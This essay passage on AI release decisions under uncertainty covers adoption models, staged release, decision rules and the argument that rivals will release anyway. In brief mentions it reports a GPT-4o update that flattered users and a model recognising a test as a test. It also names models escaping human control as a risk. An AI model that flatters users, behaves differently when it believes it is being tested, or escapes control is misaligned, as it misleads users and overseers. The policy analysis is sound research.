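Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about a new technology's risk as time passes, whether or not anyone uses it. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. It is best for the sectors with the least potential for harm to switch first and for the others to follow as confidence grows.

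In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, there is initially a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent, and after 40 to about 3 per cent. If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it improves by 3.8 per cent, almost 60. The faster-improving technology should spread more slowly because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of them. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, so these adoption times are not forecasts.

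They also find that private companies adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the harm. In the worked example, if the company would bear only a tenth of the loss of 1,000, even a perfect study saves it 5 on average, while the delay costs it 9.5. A board that counts only the company's own losses will never wait, even though waiting for that study would clearly be better for society as a whole.

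In the main model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that more use makes discovery more likely. If they can also stop using it, early adoption looks much better. When the harm is ten times as large as the benefit and the future counts almost as much as the present, a planner with no chance to learn should adopt only if the probability of harm is below 10 per cent. With learning by use, full adoption is justified in Gans's model up to about 18 per cent, because the planner finds out in the first period and can stop before the second.

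The same thing happens in the worked example if the company can withdraw the product after a tenth of the harm. Releasing now is worth 95 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, which is better than waiting a year for a perfect study. But if the company can't withdraw the product, it learns of the danger from users' experience too late to prevent the loss, and releasing is worth 45 as before.

Gans reaches a more mixed conclusion for irreversible adoption. An optimistic planner who can learn about the technology should adopt less at first than one who can't, but a pessimistic planner may still benefit from adopting a little as an experiment. Gans also argues that laboratory tests can't replace use, because they can measure a technology's direct effects but not what happens once large numbers of people change their behaviour in response. A test can show whether a chatbot writes good essays, but not what schools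 will be like when every pupil has one.

OpenAI has defended step-by-step release on similar grounds. *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, argued that laboratory work can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so learning from real use is a critical part of making later systems safer. OpenAI also earns money from each release, so it has a motive to believe this, but its own record gives the argument some support. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In earlier tests, a small number of users had seemed to like the update, though some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. After the full release, people noticed the problem almost at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

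This case suits Gans's argument because the fault was easy to see and the model was hosted. A board can learn little from it about a fault that takes years to appear or a product the company can't withdraw.

### Technology speed limits

In practice companies learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in one model. A technology has a level, which can stand for how widely people use it or how far its developer has taken it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. A company learns more both by raising the level and by letting time pass at the same level. It can never lower the level.

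That last condition builds irreversibility into the model. A company that holds back now can still expand later, but one that expands now must stay at the higher level even if bad news arrives. The company gains information either way, but raising the level commits it and waiting delays the benefits. The two kinds of information can also affect each other. For example, a company might run a clean trial and learn a year later that the AI model had recognised it as a trial, which would change what the clean result meant.

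The model also includes a regulator, who usually knows less than the company, never more, and doesn't know what the company will learn. The company is more willing than she is to take risks, either because outsiders bear much of the harm or because it captures an unusually large share of the gains. She could use taxes or a permanent ceiling, among other policies. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level in each period. The regulator sets each cap at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself with only her own information, and she adjusts it as she learns more. Below the cap, the company chooses freely and pays nothing.

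The paper's first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case for the regulator than the speed limit, whatever the company might learn and whatever appetite for risk the model allows it. This is a maximin standard, which ranks policies by their worst outcome. The proof starts with a company that knows nothing the regulator doesn't. With such a company, she can't do better than steer the technology herself, and the speed limit achieves the same result. The harder step is showing that a better-informed company never leaves her worse off. If it goes slower than the cap, it must have a good reason, such as bad news or the hope of useful news soon. Since the company is more willing to take risks than she is, a reason strong enough to slow it down would slow her down too. She can therefore let it slow down when it chooses and only has to stop it from going too fast.

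The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to her policy. A policy is time-consistent if she never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in at least one. If a policy lacks this property, a company might push ahead or hold back to influence the rules it faces later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that achieves the best worst case.

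A board has a similar relationship with its executives, who know more than the directors do and are often more eager to release. The board could cap the number of users, or the number of tasks a model performs without supervision, and let executives choose any level up to the cap. The cap should cover use inside the company as well. But the analogy fails if the executives are more cautious than the board, because they might hold back for reasons the directors would reject.

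A speed limit also delays the benefits of a product that executives have found to be safe but can't prove safe to the directors. And the theorems don't specify what the limit should be. To calculate the best one, the directors need a probability of harm and some idea of what they would learn from each further step. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where real limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Going slowly also gives engineers and governments time to make a harmful technology safer, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the model can include this benefit.

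### How a staged release works, and when it fails

A staged release puts this idea into practice. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend something similar for regulators, who would first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial. If they chose a trial, they would use its results to decide between public release and withdrawal.

Suppose that the company in the example gives 5 per cent of its customers access for a year. If the product is safe, it earns 0.5 in that year (5 per cent of the 10 that a full first year would bring) and 90 afterwards. If the product is dangerous and the company notices in time, the loss is 50 instead of 1,000. The plan is worth about

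36 + 47.5*d*,

where *d* is now the share of dangers that the trial and the year's study catch between them. For most values of *d*, this is slightly less than the value of studying the product in private, because some customers get hurt. The trial has to make up for that by catching more. If private study would catch 30 per cent of dangers and the trial raises this to 60, the value goes from 50.5 to about 64.5.

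If the trial cannot detect the harm, the plan is worth 36, less than the 45 from releasing to everyone at once, because the company has delayed the release without gaining any protection. This can happen when the harm appears late. From the 1940s, doctors gave many pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked it to a rare cancer in daughters who were by then in their teens and early twenties, so a one-year trial of any size would have missed this cancer.

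A trial like that can also do harm by making people more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, point out that when harms are rare and extreme, a developer grows more optimistic with each stage that passes without a disaster. It can become confident enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. To guard against this, they propose a limit on development that changes only when the regulator's own view of the risk changes. A board could protect itself similarly by refusing to count a year without incident as evidence about harms that take longer than a year to appear.

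A staged release also fails if the small release spreads by itself. In 1957, 26 swarms of African honeybees escaped from a research apiary in Brazil, and their descendants reached Texas in 1990. Meta's limited release of LLaMA failed in the same way, but much faster. In such a case, the company may discover the danger during the trial and still lose the full 1,000, so the plan is worth 36 however good the monitoring is.

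Finally, a trial may differ too much from full use. Companies tend to choose early users they trust, who are unlikely to include the criminals who will try the product later. A small trial can also miss rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 5,000 users has only about a 5 per cent chance of including a single case. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the investor Gaurav Tewari (2026) considers companies that adopt AI for their own work. He calculates that a pilot beats waiting only when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs, and argues that "start small" is incomplete advice unless the lessons carry over to full scale. His model counts only the adopting company's profits, but a board worried about public harm has the same reason to ask what would be different with a thousand times as many users.

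### A release that OpenAI could not recall

Releasing in stages offers little protection when a company publishes model weights, so the company has to do most of its learning beforehand. On 11 July 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would postpone the following week's launch of an open-weight model, which anybody could download and run. OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas first. Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI published two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

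The delay lasted about three weeks. In the worked example, if the loss from waiting builds up evenly over the year, three weeks of waiting loses about 0.55 on average, and the extra tests are worth it if they catch slightly more than 1 per cent of dangers. A short delay before an irreversible step is easy to justify, unless a competitor's launch makes the loss over those weeks unusually large. The same arithmetic doesn't justify repeating the delay indefinitely, because each further round of tests has to find something the earlier ones missed.

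OpenAI also tested for a danger that a trial with ordinary users would probably have missed. Its researchers retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. They reported that it still did not reach the level the company classes as High. The test let OpenAI learn about one kind of misuse without first letting it happen, although other people, with no time limit, may find better ways to retrain the model.

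Even when a release can't be undone, a developer may be able to do it in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse before releasing each larger one. It could withhold the next version even though it couldn't take back those already published. A company can also offer a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. That would reveal many ordinary faults, but not what people will do once they have the weights and can remove the safeguards.

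## Ways to choose without reliable probabilities

In the worked example on waiting, the product had a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Under deep uncertainty, directors can't justify that figure or any other, but they still have to vote. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which often lead to different choices.

Suppose a board can release a product to the public, release it as a hosted service to a limited group of vetted customers, or hold it back. The payoffs below count the benefits and harms to everyone, not just to the company.

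| Option | If the product is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | −1,000 |
| Limited release | 40 | −80 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

A limited release brings less benefit, but the company can stop it before most of the harm happens.

### Expected value

Let *p* be the chance that the product is dangerous. The expected value of full release is 100 × (1 − *p*) − 1,000 × *p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. The expected value of limited release is 40 − 120*p*, and that of holding is 0. Full release is therefore best when *p* is below about 6 per cent, limited release is best between about 6 and 33 per cent, and holding is best above that.

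As with waiting, directors can disagree about *p* and still vote the same way, since limited release is best at both 10 and 30 per cent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) describes a similar method, called breakeven analysis, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a government should adopt it even if nobody can estimate the benefits more precisely. The method fails when the estimates fall on both sides of a threshold. Directors who put *p* at 4 and 8 per cent should vote differently, and they may have no evidence to settle who is right.

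Choosing by expected value also assumes that the average outcome is what matters. An insurer with thousands of similar policies will come close to the average, but a company releases a particular product only once. If full release has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster, it still has the highest expected value, 45 against 34 for limited release. Defenders of the rule reply that if this seems reckless, the board has assigned too small a loss to the disaster.

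The rule misleads most easily when somebody makes up *p* just to fill in the formula. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who, if pressed, could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, although nobody would think of acting on it. If *p* comes from a calculation, it should also include the chance that the calculation is wrong.

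One old way to get a probability without evidence is to treat all outcomes as equally likely. With two outcomes, *p* is 50 per cent, limited release is worth −20, and the board should hold. But if somebody lists three safe outcomes and one dangerous one, *p* drops to 25 per cent and limited release is worth 10. Sunstein calls this principle essentially arbitrary. He also recalls that in 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes mocked people for coping with uncertainty by assuming that the future will resemble the present, or by copying everybody else. Keynes called these habits "pretty, polite techniques, made for a well-panelled Board Room". A director who argues that AI will be fine because earlier technologies were is using the first of them.

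### Maximin

Maximin ranks the options by their worst outcomes and doesn't use probabilities. Here the worst outcomes are −1,000, −80 and 0, so the board chooses to hold, the option whose worst outcome is 0.

Maximin doesn't account for how much the board gives up by holding. The board would still hold under this rule if a safe limited release were worth 40,000 instead of 40, or if the worst loss from limited release were 1 instead of 80. The result depends heavily on the zeros in the bottom row, which reflect an assumption that holding can't hurt anyone. If the product were a medicine and holding it back during an epidemic could lead to a loss of 200, maximin would favour limited release.

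John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, recommended it only when the person choosing can't estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to regulation, with an example that Sunstein retells. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second is clearly better. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block a decision by inventing a catastrophe.

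The condition that the decision-maker must care little about the gains it gives up is often the hardest for a board to meet. A company might care little about giving up a slightly better chatbot, but it would care much more about giving up a system that could help cure diseases.

Sunstein (2020) argues in *Maximin* that the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" because it is likely to make people worse off, but he finds it attractive under four conditions. In two of them, the worst case is so likely or so terrible that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could also justify eliminating it. Maximin therefore adds most in the other two, when very bad outcomes are more probable than moderately bad ones or when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even then, Sunstein (2024) warns, eliminating the worst case may cost too much, give up enormous benefits, or create new risks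 that are just as uncertain.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951 that also counts missed benefits. An option's regret is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff the board could have had if it had known the truth. The best payoff is 100, from full release, if the product is safe, and 0, from holding, if it is dangerous. The board chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

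| Option | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Limited release | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Hold | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The board therefore chooses limited release. Wrongly approving a release and wrongly refusing one both cause regret, so the rule suits directors who expect to defend their decision however it turns out. Like maximin, though, it gives a remote possibility the same weight as a likely one.

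The ranking can also depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose the board first rules out full release as too dangerous. The best payoff from a safe product is now 40, so the largest regret from holding falls to 40, while limited release still has a largest regret of 80. The board should now hold, even though it has only removed an option it was going to reject anyway. An executive who wants a limited release could exploit this by keeping full release on the agenda.

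Adding an option can have the same effect. Suppose the company could hold the product and pay for public defences against this kind of danger, which would bring a gain of 30 if the danger is real and waste 20 if it isn't. The largest regret is 120 for the new option, 110 for limited release and 100 for holding. To keep its largest regret as small as possible, the board should now switch from limited release to holding, even though it doesn't buy the defences.

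Defenders can reply that people do regret a missed opportunity more when they really had it. But then the board needs to be honest about which options it has. It should repeat the calculation, leaving out each rejected option in turn, and be suspicious of the result if it changes.

### Maxmin expected utility

Directors who can't agree on a single probability may still agree on a range. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule, maxmin expected utility, that works with a range. The board calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

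Suppose *p* could be anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent. Both kinds of release do worst at 30 per cent, where full release is worth 100 − 330 = −230 and limited release is worth 40 − 36 = 4. Holding is worth 0 whatever *p* is, so the board chooses limited release because it has the best worst case.

The rule explains a common preference that expected value can't. In an example Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they bet on red or black. No single probability for the second urn can justify both preferences, because if red is less likely than 50 per cent, black must be more likely. Somebody who considers a range of probabilities and judges each bet by the worst one can consistently prefer the first urn.

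The rule gives the same answer as expected value when the range is a single number, and the same answer as maximin when the range runs from 0 to 100 per cent. The decision can therefore depend heavily on who sets the range. In the example, limited release beats holding by only 4, and if one more adviser persuades the board to extend the range to 34 per cent, the board should hold. The rule also ignores how much support each estimate has. If nine experts say 1 per cent and one says 30, the board reaches the same decision as if all ten had said 30. The board would be wise to settle the range, and whose estimates count, before anyone works out which option wins.

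### The precautionary principle

Environmental law often relies on the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the 1992 Rio Declaration as an example of the weak form. Under the declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A board that follows the weak form doesn't wait for proof of harm before taking precautions, but it can still consider what they cost.

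The Wingspread Declaration, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, officials and activists, calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. Some stronger versions of the precautionary principle would stop an activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur. No developer of a frontier model could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because testing without a failure only puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

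Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A country that rejects nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. The strong form would forbid the reactor, the coal plant and going without electricity, because all three are dangerous. He argues that people think the principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. That helps explain why governments are cautious about different things. Europe has taken more precautions than the United States over hormones in beef, but fewer over mad cow disease in beef and blood donations.

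*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposed two narrower principles. The first, based on option value, is that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know its size or likelihood, they should pay something to keep the option of preventing it later. The second is that they should take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. Both principles count against full release in the payoff table, but neither determines how much benefit the board should give up for safety.

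In the 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge that the principle leads to paralysis. Steel argues that a precaution should be proportional to the threat, as judged by two tests. Under the consistency test, a version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. Under the efficiency test, decision-makers should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass.

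A board could apply this to the table by adopting the rule "take no step that could plausibly cause a loss above 500". The rule forbids full release but allows the other two options. Of those, limited release gives up less of the possible benefit than holding because it keeps 40. If holding could also cause a loss above 500, the rule would forbid it too, and the board would have to revise the rule or choose a different precaution.

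Steel's tests keep the principle from forbidding everything, at least when some precaution is much less dangerous than the threat. But the board still has to choose the cut-off and decide what counts as plausible. With a cut-off of 50 instead of 500, the rule would forbid limited release as well, and the board would hold the technology back.

### When the possible loss has no limit

The table uses an assumed loss of 1,000 for the disaster. For a technology that might destroy civilisation, nobody knows what number to use. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the expected value in such cases may not be finite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

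Expected loss can grow without limit even when larger losses are less likely. Suppose that a loss of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance, a loss of 10,000 has a 0.2 per cent chance, and so on, with each tenfold larger loss five times less likely. These losses add 10, 20, 40 and so on to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If each tenfold larger loss were 20 times less likely, the amounts would be 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total would never exceed 20.

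Weitzman assumes that economic shocks follow a bell curve, on which extreme shocks are extraordinarily rare. Economists have to estimate the width of the curve from a limited record, so they can't rule out that it is much wider than they estimate. Once they allow for this, the probability of a shock falls much more slowly as its size increases, which statisticians call a fat tail. Meanwhile, in the standard economic model, an extra unit of consumption becomes exponentially more valuable as shocks get worse and leave people poorer. That value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this means that society should sacrifice almost anything today to have a little more in a disaster. More data make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite with any finite amount of data.

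Weitzman didn't think infinity was a usable answer, so he put a floor under consumption. The floor depends on how much society values its own survival, and under the theorem the result grows without limit as this value rises. If the value is about 100 times annual consumption per person, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1 per cent. Economists can make the result finite by choosing a floor, but the result then depends on a number they don't know how to choose. Weitzman thought the only legitimate way to avoid this problem was to have strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited.

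In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, William Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that zero consumption is infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive. Even with a fat tail, the theorem holds only if the probabilities fall slowly compared with how fast the harm grows. Nordhaus examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that disasters were common, but that the tail was probably not fat enough for the theorem to apply.

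Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, their enormous expected harm has no bearing on what a government should do. This criticism seems the most useful to a board, which has to choose between options and doesn't need to know the total expected harm. The historical evidence is less reassuring for a new technology, because no country's records include a catastrophe from advanced AI. Nordhaus still concluded that people should stay alert to extreme events, and listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was much more committed to his basic ideas than to the technical details.

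If the payoff table's loss from a disaster under full release were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, full release would be best only when *p* is below about 0.006 per cent. The choice between limited release and holding would stay the same, as long as limited release still kept the loss to 80. A board that has already rejected full release should therefore spend its time checking the figure of 80 instead of debating the size of the larger loss.

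### Robust Decision Making

Robust Decision Making is a method for finding a plan that does reasonably well in many plausible futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out at RAND, an American research institute, in the 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of these futures, then look for what the futures in which it fails have in common. They change the plan to deal with those failures, test it again, and show the decision-makers what each version gains and gives up.

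RAND researchers used the method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California. They found that its plan was most vulnerable if the region became much drier, less rain soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced the water it imported. The agency could then strengthen the plan against that combination without first agreeing on how likely it was.

A board can do something similar on a small scale. Suppose that a limited release might leak, for instance because somebody steals the model's weights, and that a leak of a dangerous product causes the full loss of 1,000. If the chance of danger is 10 per cent, limited release still has a higher expected value than holding unless the chance of a leak is above about 30 per cent. If the chance of danger is 30 per cent, a 1.5 per cent chance of a leak is enough to make holding better. The directors now know to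 worry about likely danger combined with weak security. They could ask the engineers for better security or a smaller release, then repeat the calculation.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues, notes that planners widely use Robust Decision Making for climate and disaster risks, but that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested and depends heavily on context. The review also notes that cost-benefit analysis handles high uncertainty poorly and struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. It leaves open which method should guide a release decision. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) offers Robust Decision Making as an alternative to policies that break down when their assumptions fail. It argues that without such a method, people either can't act because they disagree about the assumptions, or trust a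 plan that fails when the future differs from what they assumed.

Hydrologists can check the water agency's models of rivers and rainfall against decades of records, but nobody has a comparable model of how releasing an AI system leads to harm. Analysts also can't test a plan against a danger that nobody has thought of. And because they choose the simulated futures without knowing how likely each one is, a plan that succeeds in 900 of 1,000 futures doesn't necessarily have a 90 per cent chance of success, though a director may read the result that way.

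## The argument that a rival will proceed anyway

The payoff table left out the possibility that someone else releases the technology if the company holds it back. Often a rival is building something similar, and an executive can then argue that holding it back won't make anyone safer.

The argument is most persuasive when it comes from a careful company. If that company stops and a less careful one continues, the danger arrives anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards. The company that stopped also loses influence over other developers and governments, as well as revenue that could have paid for safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub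 Pachocki, writes that people will need powerful, well-aligned models to defend against dangerous ones. He calls this the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warns that it must not become an excuse for recklessness.

### What a rival's release changes

Suppose a dangerous product does a fixed amount of harm once anyone releases it, and later releases add no more. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equivalent product anyway, a company that holds back reduces the expected harm by only a fifth.

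That doesn't make the release a good idea. In the payoff table, with a 10 per cent chance of danger, full release is worth 100 − 110 = −10, so the board should refuse. If a rival has an 80 per cent chance of releasing anyway, the company's choice matters only in the other 20 per cent of cases, so releasing is worth −2. The result is still negative because the discount applies to the benefits as well as the harm, since a rival's product that would do the same damage would also bring users the same benefits.

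To justify the release, the company therefore needs a benefit that the rival wouldn't provide, such as better safety research. The rival's plans reduce how much that benefit must be worth, from more than 10 to more than 2, but a board should still ask what the benefit is and who receives it, since executives can easily mistake the company's revenue for a public good. The board should also ask how soon the rival would release its own version. If it would take a year, holding back gives other people a year to prepare.

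The discount almost disappears when each release adds its own risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control. Two such models roughly double the risk, to 1.99 per cent if the chances are independent. Even if a rival is 80 per cent likely to release its model, a company that holds back its own lowers the total risk by 0.99 percentage points, almost the full 1 per cent. Harm from bad medical advice also grows with the number of people who use a poorly safeguarded model.

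Misuse looks more like a fixed harm, because a terrorist who can already get help from one model may not need another. But Williams and colleagues point out that the harm is fixed only if the terrorist knows about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both. They consider the last condition unlikely, because the two models may be good at different things.

The 0.8 probability that the rival will proceed may also depend on what the company does. If the rival is hurrying only because it expects to lose the race, it might slow down once the company does. If that cut the probability to 0.4, holding back would remove 60 per cent of a fixed harm instead of 20. Two companies can even use each other's plans to justify releasing, although both would have preferred to wait.

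### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five companies could each release the same dangerous technology, and that one release is enough to cause the harm. Each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the technology safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It can arise even if all five companies are careful and want what is best for everyone. The company that releases is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. If all five rely on the same tests, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a release falls towards 10 per cent.

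Physicists had a similar problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about evidence that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt at secrecy failed. That April, two German chemists wrote to their country's war office about nuclear explosives.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They describe several ways to follow it, including sharing and discussing evidence before anyone acts, and deferring to a group decision. If the five companies release only when at least three judge the technology safe, the chance of wrongly releasing it falls from 41 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

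A company that can't consult its four rivals can still consider what their restraint would imply. Suppose that danger and safety were equally likely before testing, and that each company's verdict has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong either way. A company that judges the technology safe should put the chance of danger at 10 per cent. If it then learns that all four rivals independently judged it dangerous, the odds become 729 to 1 in favour of danger. This complicates the argument that a rival will proceed anyway, because a company's release makes the most difference when no rival would release, and in that case the rivals may have seen a danger that it missed.

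Deferring to others has its own problems. Rivals may be holding back because their product isn't ready, in which case their restraint is weak evidence about safety. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who acted against the views of their contemporaries. They also describe the reverse problem, in which any one party can block a project. If five companies each have a veto over a safe technology, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them blocks it.

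Another objection is that careless companies won't defer. How much this matters depends on how careless they are. If four companies follow the majority and the fifth follows its own judgement, with the same 10 per cent chance of error, the chance of a wrongful release is only about 10 per cent. If the fifth would release with probability 0.8 whatever the others thought, the other four's deference only reduces the chance from 87 to 80 per cent. A board therefore needs evidence about its rivals and shouldn't assume they are all as reckless as the worst one.

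### Rivals in the companies' own rules

By October 2025, at least six AI companies had published safety rules that explicitly or implicitly take competitors' models into account, according to Williams and colleagues. OpenAI added such a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The clause allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

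The last condition stops OpenAI from undercutting its rival, but the least careful company still determines how far everyone else may go. The condition on overall risk is also weaker than it looks, because each company can say that it adds little risk. If six companies each add an independent 1 per cent risk, the total is almost 6 per cent.

Confirming what a rival has done is also difficult. A company may not know what safeguards a competitor uses. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't tell for certain whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They also compare the AI companies to several asbestos mines that employed the same worker, who would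 have become ill even if any one of the mines had taken precautions. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every mine liable.

Anthropic has changed its position on rivals several times. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy allowed an exception for reckless competitors only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection.

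The February 2026 revision went further by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't commit to the second list on its own. It still promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises to delay them if its own protection is weaker than that of all the relevant competitors and it has strong evidence that those competitors can each make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation in the rival argument.

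The revision also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Anthropic used to need evidence about a rival before it could relax its safeguards, but now it doesn't have to delay unless it has evidence about its rivals. It admits that it will often lack enough information to tell.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the revision. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. Governments had moved slowly. And a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards, since a RAND report had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining future safeguards that were easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose. An executive was blunter about competition, telling *TIME* that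 unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and a promise it couldn't keep would have protected nobody. But the critics have a point. If a company promises to pause and then drops the promise before keeping it would require much sacrifice, rivals as well as the public have less reason to rely on its next one.

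The new policy does make it harder to rely quietly on the argument that a rival will proceed anyway. When that argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the risk report needs explicit approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The report must compare Anthropic with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to encourage regulation. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but this does not commit it to pausing.

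### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

If the companies are right that none of them can safely stop alone, they have a reason to stop together. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to let developers and governments collectively slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

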